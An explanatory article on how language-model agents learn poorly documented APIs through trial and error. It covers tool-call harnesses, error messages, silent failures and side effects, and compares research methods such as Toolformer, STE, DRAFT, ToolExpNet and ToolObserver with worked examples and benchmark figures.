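# Trial-and-error tool use by language-model agents: probing APIs, keeping the calls that work and retrying them

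## How an agent calls an unfamiliar API and what the reply tells it

In trial-and-error tool use, a software agent built on a language model finds out how an unfamiliar program behaves by sending it requests and reading the replies. The agent records the requests that worked and sends similar ones later. A language model is a program that takes text as input and continues it one small piece (a token) at a time. Training sets the numbers inside the model, called weights, which stay fixed in ordinary use, so the agent usually has to store what it finds out somewhere else.

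An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Many of its actions are calls to tools, the functions and APIs that its operator lets it use. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls that a program accepts from other programs. For example, a program can get tomorrow's forecast by sending a short structured message to a weather service's API, which sends a similar message back.

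### The tool call

To call an API, the model writes a function's name and arguments, which are the values for the function's parameters, and the application around the model makes the call. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide for researchers, the model writes the function name `get_weather` and the location Vienna. The application then calls a weather API and adds the returned data to the model's input.

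Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the harness queries the model, it gets back either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the existing input and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. One turn can contain hundreds of calls. Each new input begins with the whole of the previous one, so an earlier reply can influence a later call.

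Before the first call, the model has only a description of the tool. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a name, documentation, parameters and an executable function. The model's input contains the first three but not the function's code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification through which services offer tools to agents, makes the same division. Its tool definitions include a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters and the values they may take (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026).

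In an invented example, an agent has a tool, `convert`, whose documentation contains one sentence ("Converts an amount from one currency to another") and lists three parameters: `amount`, `from` and `to`. The service also requires a fourth parameter missing from the documentation, `unit`, which determines whether the result is in euros or euro cents. A user asks the agent to convert a 200-dollar hotel bill into euros and file it as an expense claim. At a rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar, the correct amount is 180 euros.

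### Why tools are badly documented

Hallinan and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a tool may be opaque to the agent that calls it. Documentation opacity means that the tool behaves regularly enough to describe, but the description is missing or wrong. The `unit` parameter is an example, and one more sentence of documentation would fix it. Intrinsic opacity means that the behaviour is too complex to write down. A search engine may take only a single string, yet even its makers cannot predict how it will rank the results of every query. An agent can work out what `unit` does in a call or two, but even many calls to a search engine give it only a rough picture of how the engine behaves.

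Unclear documentation is common, partly because anyone can publish a tool without having its description checked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools under the protocol. They found that 3,449 gave wrong parameter meanings and 3,093 did not describe the return value. They attribute this to a habit of writing the code first and the description last.

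Ordinary web APIs have a related weakness, because their documentation was often written for human readers. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions in *SilentProbe*. Only 15.2% had any machine-checkable constraint, such as a list of permitted values or a numeric limit, and 29.4% had no description at all. Some rules cannot be expressed in a schema anyway. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that has since become part of the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of a flight date, which a schema can require to be formatted as a date but not to be in the future.

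### Attempt, record, reuse

An agent in this position can work in three steps. It attempts a call, records what worked and reuses the record. With the currency tool, the attempts might go like this:

| Call | Arguments | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| First | `amount` 200, `from` USD, `to` EUR | Error: missing parameter `unit`, expected "major" or "minor" |
| Second | the same, plus `unit` "minor" | Success: 18000 |
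| Third | the same, but `unit` "major" | Success: 180.00 |

The agent bases its first attempt on the documentation, and the service rejects the call. The rejection is useful because it contains the missing parameter's name and both legal values. The agent picks "minor", a reasonable guess because some payment services count money in cents, and the service returns 18000. If that figure were in euros, the exchange rate would be 90 euros to the dollar. An agent that compares this with any plausible rate has grounds to try the other value.

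Some errors are less helpful. Li and colleagues sent deliberately altered calls to commercial APIs through Monid, an intermediary service they are affiliated with. Monid checks each call against the published schema before passing it on, and all 113 of its rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values. The 14 rejections from the vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent would have to guess what was wrong.

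The error text also has to reach the model. Under an earlier, ambiguous wording of MCP, some harnesses intercepted such errors. In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the model would send a date in 2024, get no explanation and repeat the same request three times, according to the proposal about flight dates. Under the current specification, harnesses should pass these errors on to the model. Wording matters too, and a stronger model does not make up for poor wording. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) found this in 15,120 trials with five OpenAI models, comparing six error texts for each failure.

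The agent must now decide what to record. It could save the third call as it stands or the more general rule that "major" gives whole euros, and it could also save the failed calls as a warning. If it saved every call the service accepted, it would include the second one, which is wrong by a factor of 100.

The choice of test matters as much as the choice of record. If the agent had tried the tool on Japanese yen, which has no smaller unit in use, "minor" and "major" would have returned the same number, and "minor" would have seemed correct. Li and colleagues ran into this problem on real services. They set aside 42 of the 135 parameters they probed because a valid value gave the same result as leaving the parameter out, so the test could not show whether the service was using the parameter.

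One success is also weak evidence when behaviour varies from run to run. Zhu and Cai (2026) note in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that if an agent succeeds with probability *p* on a single run and its errors are independent, it succeeds *k* times in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 0.9, the probability of eight successes in a row is about 0.43.

Later, the agent has to decide whether a stored call fits the task and, if the call fails, whether to retry it. It can reuse the saved conversion call for the next hotel bill by changing the amount. After a timeout, it may make sense to send the same call again. If the error is about an argument, the agent has to change the call, and if a password has expired, it needs a person's help.

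Retrying with changed arguments works only if the agent can find the right value. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, twelve models queried services whose documentation did not list all the accepted search terms. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried another term 11 times. They tried synonyms that did not include the accepted word, and none returned anything.

*Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) uses an agent that is instructed to run a short series of test calls on each API and change its approach as errors come in. The agent labels an API "bad" if every call fails for reasons the caller cannot fix, such as persistent authorisation errors. Otherwise, it should preferably save one to three small, safe examples for future agents to reuse.

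### Three meanings of "worked"

A call can be said to have worked in three senses. The service may have *accepted* the call, the result may be *correct*, or the agent may have *done the task without unwanted effects*. The second call in the example worked only in the first sense.

Web services use a number, the HTTP status code, to report whether they accepted a request, and codes in the 200s signal success. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, as reproduced in parlov docs' *2xx Successful*, defines these codes to mean that the server received, understood and accepted the request. The caller can still have asked for the wrong thing. The currency service, for example, correctly processed "minor" and returned cents. HTTP cannot catch this kind of mistake because, as the RFC Editor's *HTTP Semantics* notes, it has no access to what the data on the server mean.

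A success code does not guarantee that the server interpreted the request correctly. Li and colleagues sent four versions of one query to a commercial people-search service, and all four returned code 200. A search for people of rank `vp` at companies with "51,200" employees (the service's notation for 51 to 200) found 28,417 people. Changing `vp` to `vice_president` found none. Writing the range as "51-200" found 160,884, the same number as omitting the range, so the service had dropped the filter and still reported success. An agent probably would not notice this error because the records look plausible, though it might question an empty result.

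Across 27 vendors, how the publisher had stated a rule predicted what happened when a call broke it. Excluding calls that the servers interpreted correctly anyway, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable rule returned an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. Monid's own check produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the result shows the value of enforcing a schema more than any difference in care between vendors.

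*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents notice a wrong result that arrives without an error, by planting faults in the tools of six models over 24 multi-step tasks. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a well-formed but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had succeeded, so part of the 58.8% may be general wariness. An added instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the two models that received it. The six models were not the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may do better, but an exchange rate that is off by 30 percent is much harder to spot than one that is off by a factor of 100.

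An agent can reach the correct result and still get the task wrong. Suppose it files the expense claim for 18,000 euros straight after the second call, then notices the mistake, converts again and files a second claim for 180. Both services accepted everything from the second conversion onwards, and the final figure is correct, but the employer now has two claims for one hotel bill. Zhu and Cai point out that a technically successful call can violate an institution's policy or a user's unstated preference, and that a series of individually permitted calls can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved.

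Confirming that a task is done in this fuller sense requires checking the state of the world afterwards. The experiment on error messages compared the final state of every service with the state that a reference series of calls produces. A check like this, separate from the agent's own opinion, is called a verifier. Agents working on live services often lack the verifier that benchmarks provide.

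### Calls that read and calls that write

Trial and error can do more harm with a tool that writes than with one that only reads. In the example, `convert` only reads, so the agent can call it ten times with a wrong `unit` without changing anything. Filing a claim is a write, so it has a side effect, a lasting change in the world, which the agent cannot undo by calling again with better arguments.

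Li and colleagues limited their study to read-only services that charged at most two cents a call, and the whole study cost under eight dollars, including language-model fees. Reads still carry some risk, because a service may charge for them and because, as Zhu and Cai point out, they can bring sensitive information into the model's input.

Kraishan's results show the same divide. Agents often missed wrong values, but these hardly changed the final state of the simulated services: 60.4% of those runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, against 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. Kraishan's explanation is that a wrong value the agent only reads changes what it reports to the user but not the environment. In the hotel case, the agent also writes the figure into a claim, so the claim contains the error.

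An agent cannot always tell from a tool's name whether the tool writes data. MCP lets a tool's author attach hints that it is read-only, destructive or idempotent (repeating a call has no further effect). According to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026), a tool without hints counts as one that writes data, may destroy it and may be unsafe to call again. Many servers ship without hints, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply these defaults. Hints can also be false, since a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Firmer protection has to come from limits on what the tool can access or from the service itself. For example, a service can accept an idempotency key, a label the caller sends with a call and any repeats so that the service carries out the call only once.

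### Where the experience is kept

Once the agent has the right call, the lesson about `unit` can go to one of three places.

The nearest place to keep this information is the current input. The error, the 18000 and the 180.00 are all in the text that the model receives at the next step, and that alone can be enough for it to get the next conversion right. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that the model does better because of what is in its input, with no change to its weights. However, the input has a maximum length, and when a Codex conversation approaches a set limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, as Bolin describes. The shorter version may omit a detail like the value of `unit`, and a new conversation starts without it.

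External memory lasts longer because the agent or its harness writes the lesson to a file or database and puts it back into the input when a later task needs it. The record can be a note, a working example, corrected documentation or a skill (a stored procedure that an agent can load and follow). A person can read, correct or delete it. The record helps only if the harness retrieves it at the right time, and it will retrieve a false entry such as "use minor" as readily as a true one.

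The third place is the model's weights. Developers can collect successful calls and train the model on them, either by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, or by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model can then fill in `unit` without a note in its input. But someone has to run the training, and if the service later renames the parameter, developers can't correct the model by editing a single line.

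## Practising on an API before any task arrives: Toolformer and STE

Developers can let a model practise on an API before users bring it any tasks, and keep the successful calls. In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues at Meta did this with GPT-J, a language model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a question-answering system, a calculator, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a calendar. These tools just return information, so a bad call wasted only computing time.

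### Toolformer: keeping calls that make text easier to predict

Toolformer used ordinary web text as practice material. For each tool, the researchers wrote a prompt with a few examples of its use, and GPT-J proposed places in a passage where a call might help. Their program sampled several calls at each place and ran them. One passage gave the approximate length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometres. Just before the figure, the model inserted `QA("What is the approximate length of the Nile?")`, and the question-answering system returned "6,853 km".

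The program tested the call, with no human review, by measuring how well GPT-J predicted the next five tokens of the passage. For each token, it took the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-J gave to the token actually in the text. The loss is the weighted average of these five values, with weights falling from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth. A lower loss means a better prediction.

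The program computed the loss with no call, with the call but without its result, and with both. If *L*<sup>+</sup> is the loss with both and *L*<sup>−</sup> is the lower of the other two, the program kept the call only if

*L*<sup>−</sup> − *L*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold set separately for each tool. Including the call without its result guards against keeping a call merely because the question hints at what comes next.

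The Nile call scored 2.08. Such a score could arise if, to use invented values, the loss was 2.90 with no call, 2.70 with the question alone and 0.62 with the answer. Then *L*<sup>−</sup> is 2.70, the difference is 2.08, and the call passes a threshold of 1. The probability the model typically assigns to each of the next tokens rises about eightfold, from 7% to 54%.

A call "worked" if its result helped the model predict text that someone had already written. This test usually picks out sensible calls, but not always. On a page containing the phrase "catch this fast train to success", a Wikipedia search that returned a note about a song called "Fast Train" scored 0.92. A correct translation of a Portuguese heading scored only 0.70, so any single threshold that kept the translation would also have kept the song search. Schick and colleagues suggest that a little such noise may help, because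 it discourages the model from blindly following every result.

The program inserted each surviving call and its result into the original passage, leaving the rest of the text unchanged, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the resulting passages. The fine-tuned model writes calls by itself wherever one seems likely to help.

On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model's score rose from 5.2% to 29.4%, while GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 10.0%. On Web Questions, where the model relied on Wikipedia search, its score rose from 18.5% to 26.3% but stayed below GPT-3's 29.0%. The researchers attributed the remaining gap to the simple search engine and to the model's inability to rephrase a query that had returned nothing useful.

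That inability follows from the training data. The program sampled each call independently, so no example used one tool's output as input to another. It also discarded failed calls, which left no examples of a failure followed by a correction. The method was also inefficient for some tools, since more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

### One trial in STE

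Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, made failure part of the practice. Their method, simulated trial and error (STE), needs no existing text, only the API's description. A trial has four steps:

1. The model imagines a request that a user might make, such as "What is the chance of rain in Seattle for the next 7 days?"
2. It calls the API to answer the request.
3. It reads the reply and, if there is an error or something is missing, changes the call and tries again, up to a limit of four calls.
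4. It writes an answer for the imaginary user and judges, yes or no, whether it succeeded.

The model practises on each API for 15 episodes of four trials, or 60 trials in total. Within an episode, a short-term memory holds the full trajectories, so the model can avoid an error it has just made or ask about something it has just seen in a reply. The program clears these long records after each episode. A long-term memory keeps only the imagined requests and the yes-or-no verdicts from all earlier episodes. The model reads it at the start of each trial, with an instruction to try something different.

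When practising on a weather API with both short-term and long-term memory, the model asked about 16 attributes, including humidity, visibility and the UV index. Without the short-term memory, it mostly asked what the weather would be like, often on a named weekday. The API did not accept weekdays, so these calls kept failing, and the share of successful trials fell from 78.3% to 51.7%. Without the long-term memory, the model repeated itself, asking three times in identical words about the next five days in New York City.

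After practice, GPT-4 reviewed each trial and discarded those it judged bad. It checked whether the answer was informative, whether it matched the API's replies and whether the calls were appropriate. It had no answer key, so it could have passed a mistake like the 18,000 euros in the currency example.

### Stored examples and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues tested STE on 50 APIs from ToolBench, a large collection of real APIs. Forty came from the marketplace RapidAPI and ten from a smaller collection called BMTools. The RapidAPI tools were free and fast, and ChatGPT's calls to them had succeeded most often in a preliminary trial, so the sample leaves out the services that were hardest to use.

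ChatGPT did the practising. The researchers set aside 15 of the surviving examples per API as a test, correcting them by hand where necessary, and had ChatGPT paraphrase the rest into about 7,000 examples. For one method, a program found the eight examples closest to the user's request and added them to the model's input along with the documentation. For the other, the researchers fine-tuned the model on all the examples and left the documentation out of its input. The table gives the percentage of test requests for which each model chose the right API and the right arguments.

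| Model | Before STE | STE examples in the input | Fine-tuned on STE examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 10.7 | 41.7 | 73.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 32.7 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 30.1 | 47.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.5 | 75.6 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 76.3 | not tested |

Stored examples helped every model, but fine-tuning helped the small models much more than stored examples did. After fine-tuning, Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, matched GPT-4 using stored examples. The comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping experience in the weights rather than in the prompt, because the fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of examples and the others saw eight at a time.

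When the researchers removed the API's replies from the practice stage, the fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-7B scored 50.5% instead of 73.3%, even though about 90% of its calls still had valid syntax.

Many of the remaining errors involved values the model had not learned from practice. A transit API expects the code `UCTY` for Union City station, but the fine-tuned Mistral sent `UNION`. A football API lists teams by short names, but the model sent "Leeds United" instead of "Leeds".

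The scores measure whether a call matched the reference call, not whether the user got a correct answer. The researchers could not check the answers because many replies, such as tomorrow's weather, change from day to day. Some calls scored as errors may also have been acceptable. Of 30 GPT-4 errors the researchers examined, about a third were hard to judge, for instance because two search tools could both have answered the question.

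### Learning new tools without forgetting old ones

A developer can add a stored example for a new API without affecting the others, but fine-tuning a model on new tools can overwrite what it learned about old ones. Wang and colleagues measured this overwriting by splitting the APIs into four batches and training a version of Llama on one batch after another.

After the first round of training, the model scored 80.6% on the first batch of tools. Its score on those tools fell to 1.7% after the second round and zero after the third. To reduce this forgetting, the researchers used rehearsal, mixing 10% of the examples for every earlier API and 2,000 general instruction examples into each round. With rehearsal, the model scored 72.8% across all the tools after four rounds, compared with 34.7% without it and 74.1% for a model trained on everything at once. The scores of the model trained with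 rehearsal hardly changed on two tests of general ability.

Even with rehearsal, the model forgot some of what it had learned, which the average does not show. Its score on the first batch fell from 80.6% to 65.0% over the four rounds, while the model trained on everything at once scored 73.3% on that batch. The researchers also left open how to make a model deliberately forget a tool that its owner has withdrawn.

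### Imagined requests and real ones

The test requests came from the same imagined trials as the training examples, so the results do not show how well STE prepares a model for real users. The prompt told the model to write specific requests that needed only one call. All 60 requests that it imagined for the weather API name a city, and 58 begin with "What". A real user might just ask whether to take an umbrella on Saturday.

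Real requests are less tidy. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, describe users who spread what they want over several messages, combine several tasks, and mix instructions with clarifications and small talk. They argue that benchmarks without such behaviour make progress in tool use look greater than it is. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) makes a similar criticism and builds its test tasks from patterns in real conversations. Neither paper tested STE, so the size of the effect on STE is unknown. Untidy phrasing probably matters more for deciding which tool a vague request needs than for learning what an argument means, since `UCTY` is the right code however the user phrases the question.

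### DRAFT: rewriting the documentation

Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*, kept the imagined requests but used them to rewrite the tool's documentation. In each round of their system, DRAFT, one prompt has a model invent a request and its arguments, and the program runs the call. A second prompt has the model use the reply to find faults in the documentation, and a third has it write a new version and suggest what to try next.

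DRAFT rejects a new request that is too similar to an earlier one (a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their embeddings). It stops practising after five rounds, or earlier if the documentation has nearly stopped changing, which it judges by averaging the similarity in meaning and the overlap in wording between two successive versions. The average must exceed 0.75.

The researchers' record of one tool shows both the value and the risk of this. The tool lists a person's television credits in a film database, but its original description did not mention that it needs the person's ID number. The first two attempts failed for lack of a valid ID, and DRAFT added the requirement. The third used the number 12345 and found a director of *Knight Rider*, so DRAFT described the contents of a successful reply. It wrote that replies include a "success" flag after a failed call in the fourth round, then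 wrote that they do not after a successful call in the fifth. Both statements were wrong as general rules, because in the recorded replies the flag appears only when a call fails.

Longer practice can therefore make documentation worse. With GPT-4o on tasks for the film database, forcing DRAFT through all five rounds lowered the correct path rate from 88% to 80%. This rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's calls include the reference sequence of tools in the right order, regardless of any extra calls. A plain agent with the original documentation scored 71%.

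Other models can use the rewritten documentation too. GPT-4o's version raised Llama-3-70B's score from 72% to 86% on the same tasks. The search system in *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) has since adopted DRAFT to maintain its tool documentation.

### ToolExpNet: practising on pairs of tools

DRAFT still practises on one tool at a time. In *ToolExpNet*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the failures of a plain GPT-4o agent on the film tasks and traced 72% of them to relations between tools. The agent either confused two similar tools or called a tool before getting the input it needed from another.

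The ToolExpNet system records these relations as a network. One kind of link joins tools with similar descriptions, and another joins a tool to those that can use its output. A model then invents requests and expected solutions for linked pairs, and tries to solve the requests. Pairs that cause more errors come up more often in later rounds. Finally, the model writes guidance for each tool that explains how it differs from its neighbours and which tool to call first. Practising on every possible pair would take a lot of computation, but few pairs are related. A set of 282 tools had 716 links out of 39,621 possible pairs.

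To answer "What does the lead actor of Titanic look like?", for example, the agent has to find the film's ID, then its cast, then the actor's pictures. It made two unnecessary calls with DRAFT's documentation and none with ToolExpNet's guidance. Across the film tasks, calls in the wrong order fell from 17% with the plain agent to 3% with ToolExpNet, and wrong choices between similar tools fell from 13% to 4%.

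The gain over DRAFT was smaller. The table shows GPT-4o's correct path rates, in percent, on tasks for the film database and Spotify's music API, and on a difficult part of ToolBench.

| Method and who measured it | Films | Spotify | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, Qu and colleagues | 71 | 28 | 37 |
| DRAFT, Qu and colleagues | 88 | 70 | 51 |
| Plain agent, Zhang and colleagues | 57 | 51 | 37 |
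| DRAFT, Zhang and colleagues | 86 | 70 | 51 |
| ToolExpNet, Zhang and colleagues | 90 | 75 | 53 |

The two teams report similar Spotify scores for DRAFT but different scores for the plain agent, so DRAFT's gain is 42 points by one team's results and 19 by the other's. Qu and colleagues also tested an agent that kept the original Spotify documentation but could back up and try other calls during the task. It scored 65%, so most of the larger gain was possible without any practice. ToolExpNet's lead on Spotify is also small. The scores are all multiples of 1/57, so the lead is three tasks. With Llama-3-70B, ToolExpNet did slightly worse than DRAFT on ToolBench, and its guidance is about 43% longer.

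### From single calls to whole tasks

In *DOCSCHISEL*, the newest test of DRAFT, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that practising with a tool in isolation shows how it responds but misses the mistakes agents make in the middle of a longer task. Their system lets an agent attempt complete tasks, has a model diagnose the failures, and adds, removes or rewords parts of the documentation accordingly. Its average success rate was higher than DRAFT's in every setting they tried, and on average almost double the rate with the original documentation.

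This works only if someone supplies sample tasks with known solutions, so it does not let an agent practise before any task exists. It is also slower, taking about 13 minutes per tool against two for DRAFT. In one set of data-analysis tasks, a GPT-4o agent with the improved documentation picked exactly the right tools 94% of the time but completed only 56% of the tasks, which is a reason for caution about correct path rates.

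Lu and colleagues also found that documentation that helps one model can hinder another. Removing the label that marks a parameter as optional hurt GPT-4o and GLM-5 on data-analysis tasks but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 7.5 points. DRAFT's text helped other models, but it may not help every newer one.

Other methods move the practice into the task itself. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) trains a model to try out tools before relying on them, and ToolObserver, from Hallinan and colleagues, learns how undocumented tools work while carrying out the task.

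Recent work still uses practice in advance to produce training tasks. The explorer in *Davinci-Tool* (2026) starts with tools that reveal how an environment is organised and favours those it has used least. It also retrieves records of earlier episodes, much as STE uses long-term memory to steer a model away from old requests. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) has a model write the APIs as well. Its synthetic shopping app keeps products, carts and orders in a shared database, so an agent can practise a sequence of calls that depend on earlier ones, including placing an order, without charging anyone.

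## Working out undocumented tools during a task: OpaqueToolsBench

An agent can also learn about a tool while working on real tasks, instead of practising on invented requests as in STE and DRAFT. OpaqueToolsBench (Hallinan and colleagues, February 2026) measures how well this works when the documentation is missing. It compares agents using working tools without their descriptions to agents that have the true descriptions. The agents ran on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, OpenAI models from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken.

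### Functions, chess engines and search tools

The benchmark has three environments. One of them, BFCL-Opaque, has 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a common test of calling functions that do things like fetch the weather or compute the area of a polygon. The researchers replaced each function's name with a placeholder such as `function_1`. At the hardest level, the agent sees only the placeholder. One easier level adds only the function's true description, and another adds only the parameter names. The placeholders change from task to task, so the agent starts afresh each time.

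In the chess environment, the agent plays by calling one of several engines for each move. Each engine takes a board position and returns a legal move, and they all look identical to the agent. In one version, three engines have Elo ratings of 1200, 1800 and 2400. In another, four engines specialise in the opening, middlegame, endgame and late endgame. Each specialist plays at 2400 when the number of pieces on the board is within its range, and otherwise picks a legal move at random.

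BrowseComp Domains contains 830 research questions that can take dozens of searches to answer. It divides a fixed collection of documents by subject among nine search tools with names like `search_1`. A second version adds a tenth tool that searches the whole collection.

### The baselines: EasyTool and Play2Prompt

Hallinan and colleagues compared their method, ToolObserver, with two earlier ways of improving tool documentation. One of these, EasyTool, which Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024) introduced in *EASYTOOL*, has a model condense long documentation into a short description and add an example scenario with its arguments. On one collection of tools, this cut the average length of the documentation from 3,881 tokens to 103. EasyTool works well when the original documentation contains the necessary facts, but it can't supply facts that are missing.

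Play2Prompt (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does call the tools, one tool at a time. It tries calls until the tool accepts some, then works backwards, having a model write a request that each accepted call would answer. It favours examples that the agent gets wrong and uses them to test successive versions of the documentation. For one tool, the documentation listed two required parameters, `start_date` and `end_date`. Their actual names were `from` and `to`, and both were optional. Play2Prompt first found that it could leave them out, and eventually found the right names.

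Fang and colleagues tested Play2Prompt on incomplete documentation by deleting about half of the parameter descriptions at random. GPT-3.5's average accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and Play2Prompt brought it back to 87.3%. But the test left the tool descriptions and function signatures in place, whereas the hardest level of BFCL-Opaque removes those too. Fang and colleagues also note that their method fails on arguments that are hard to guess, such as a long ID that has to come from another tool.

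### How ToolObserver rewrites documentation

ToolObserver learns from the agent's attempts at whole tasks. It works in an offline mode when there are training tasks that use the same tools as the later test. Hallinan and colleagues used this mode for chess, with 200 training positions, and for search, with 83 training questions. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent attempts every training task with the current documentation, which may be empty, and the program saves the trajectories.
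2. A second model, the editor, reads the trajectories in batches of ten. For each batch, it proposes a new description of each tool.
3. The editor merges the proposals, keeping patterns that several batches support and dropping those that appear in only one or two.

The agent then starts the next round with the new descriptions. The researchers ran three rounds and used GPT-5 as the editor.

In offline mode, the editor also receives feedback on how well each attempt went. For search, the feedback is whether the agent's final answer was correct. Chess has no single correct answer, so the agent plays ten moves from each training position, and the chess program Stockfish scores the resulting board.

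The online mode, used for BFCL-Opaque, has no training tasks or correct answers. The agent attempts the user's request, and the editor rewrites the documentation using only the request, the calls, and the replies or errors. The agent then retries the same request, and the cycle repeats until the editor makes no further changes, up to a limit of ten rounds. The editor is instructed to leave a description alone if the function ran and gave the expected output. Because it has no answer key, the editor must judge what output to expect, so it may stop too early.

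### One function, from hidden to documented

An invented run on a polygon task shows how the online mode can work. A user asks for the area of a rectangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 3) and (0, 3). The agent knows only the placeholder names of its two functions.

| Call | Reply |
|---|---|
| `function_1()` | Error: missing argument `vertices` |
| `function_1(vertices=[4, 3])` | Error: each vertex must be a pair of numbers |
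| `function_1(vertices=[[0,0],[4,0],[4,3],[0,3]])` | 14 |
| `function_2(vertices=[[0,0],[4,0],[4,3],[0,3]])` | 12 |

The agent learns the parameter's name and format from the two errors. The third call runs without an error but returns the perimeter. The agent can notice this because the area of a rectangle is easy to work out, and it tries the other function.

The editor reads the four calls and writes that `function_1` returns a polygon's perimeter and `function_2` its area, and that both take a list of corner coordinates. On its next attempt, the agent can call `function_2` straight away. If the polygon had twenty irregular corners, though, the agent might accept the perimeter as the area, and the editor might then write that `function_1` returns the area.

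### Results for functions

Starting with only placeholder names, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks using ToolObserver, compared with 44% using Play2Prompt. It also got 78% of the arguments exactly right, compared with 45%.

When GPT-5 had the true descriptions but no parameters, it scored zero because it kept calling functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised its score to 86%, close to the 95% GPT-5 reached with the true documentation. When the parameter names were visible from the start, ToolObserver barely improved the score.

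The agent is scored on the same request that the editor has just read about, so these scores show that it can work out a function well enough to complete that request, but not that the new documentation would help with another. A description could score well by recording little more than the call that worked.

Hallinan and colleagues also measured how closely the learned documentation resembled the original, and say that ToolObserver consistently outperformed the baselines. At the hardest level, however, ToolObserver's documentation from GPT-5's runs scored 0.44 for similarity in meaning, below Play2Prompt's 0.51. The 0.58 they cite came from GPT-5-mini's runs. GPT-5 completed far more tasks with ToolObserver's text than with Play2Prompt's, so resemblance to the original seems a poor guide to how useful a description is.

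ToolObserver also used fewer tokens here. At the hardest level, Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens on exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, which implies roughly 230,000 for ToolObserver. The lowest ratio across the three levels was 3.5. Play2Prompt explores every tool in advance, including many that the agent never needs, while ToolObserver examines only those that the agent calls. The lower token use applies to the online mode. Offline learning needs many more attempts, and three rounds on the chess positions require 600 partial games before the test begins.

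### Results for chess and search

The table shows GPT-5's results in the other two environments. The chess figures are the percentage of moves for which it chose the best engine, and the search figures are the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| Tools | Original documentation | EasyTool | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | True documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four chess specialists | 23.5 | 23.2 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
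| Three chess strengths | 24.9 | 24.9 | 0.25 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Nine search tools | 18.1 | 18.9 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Nine search tools and a general one | 21.8 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

ToolObserver closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original and the true documentation with the chess specialists, and about a twentieth with the engines of different strengths. Picking one of the three engines at random would select the best one a third of the time, more often than GPT-5 did even after ToolObserver's three rounds.

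Hallinan and colleagues reply that this measure is strict, since the 1800 engine may be good enough to beat a weak opponent. They also estimated Elo ratings from 300 full games. ToolObserver raised GPT-5's rating from 1572 to 1756 with the engines of different strengths, and from 728 to 1020 with the specialists. The first gain is substantial, since a player rated 184 points above an opponent can expect to take about 74% of the points. With the true documentation, however, the ratings were 2341 and 1411.

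The learned descriptions help explain the shortfall. ToolObserver recommends the opening specialist for simplified positions, "especially endgames", where that engine moves at random. It describes the endgame specialist more accurately, as suited to simplified, technical positions. It describes the 1200 engine as good at finding decisive attacks and the 2400 engine as solid in defence, but omits that the 2400 engine is much stronger. Hallinan and colleagues nonetheless present these descriptions as evidence that ToolObserver learns when to use each tool.

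The prompts may have made it harder for the editor to write down a ranking. In the merging step, they instruct the editor not to name other tools in its final descriptions, and "the strongest of the three" compares one tool with others.

OpaqueToolsBench classes the chess engines as intrinsically opaque, or too complex to document fully. Yet GPT-5 chose the best engine every time when each description stated the engine's Elo strength, so the information needed for this choice is easy to document, though hard to discover.

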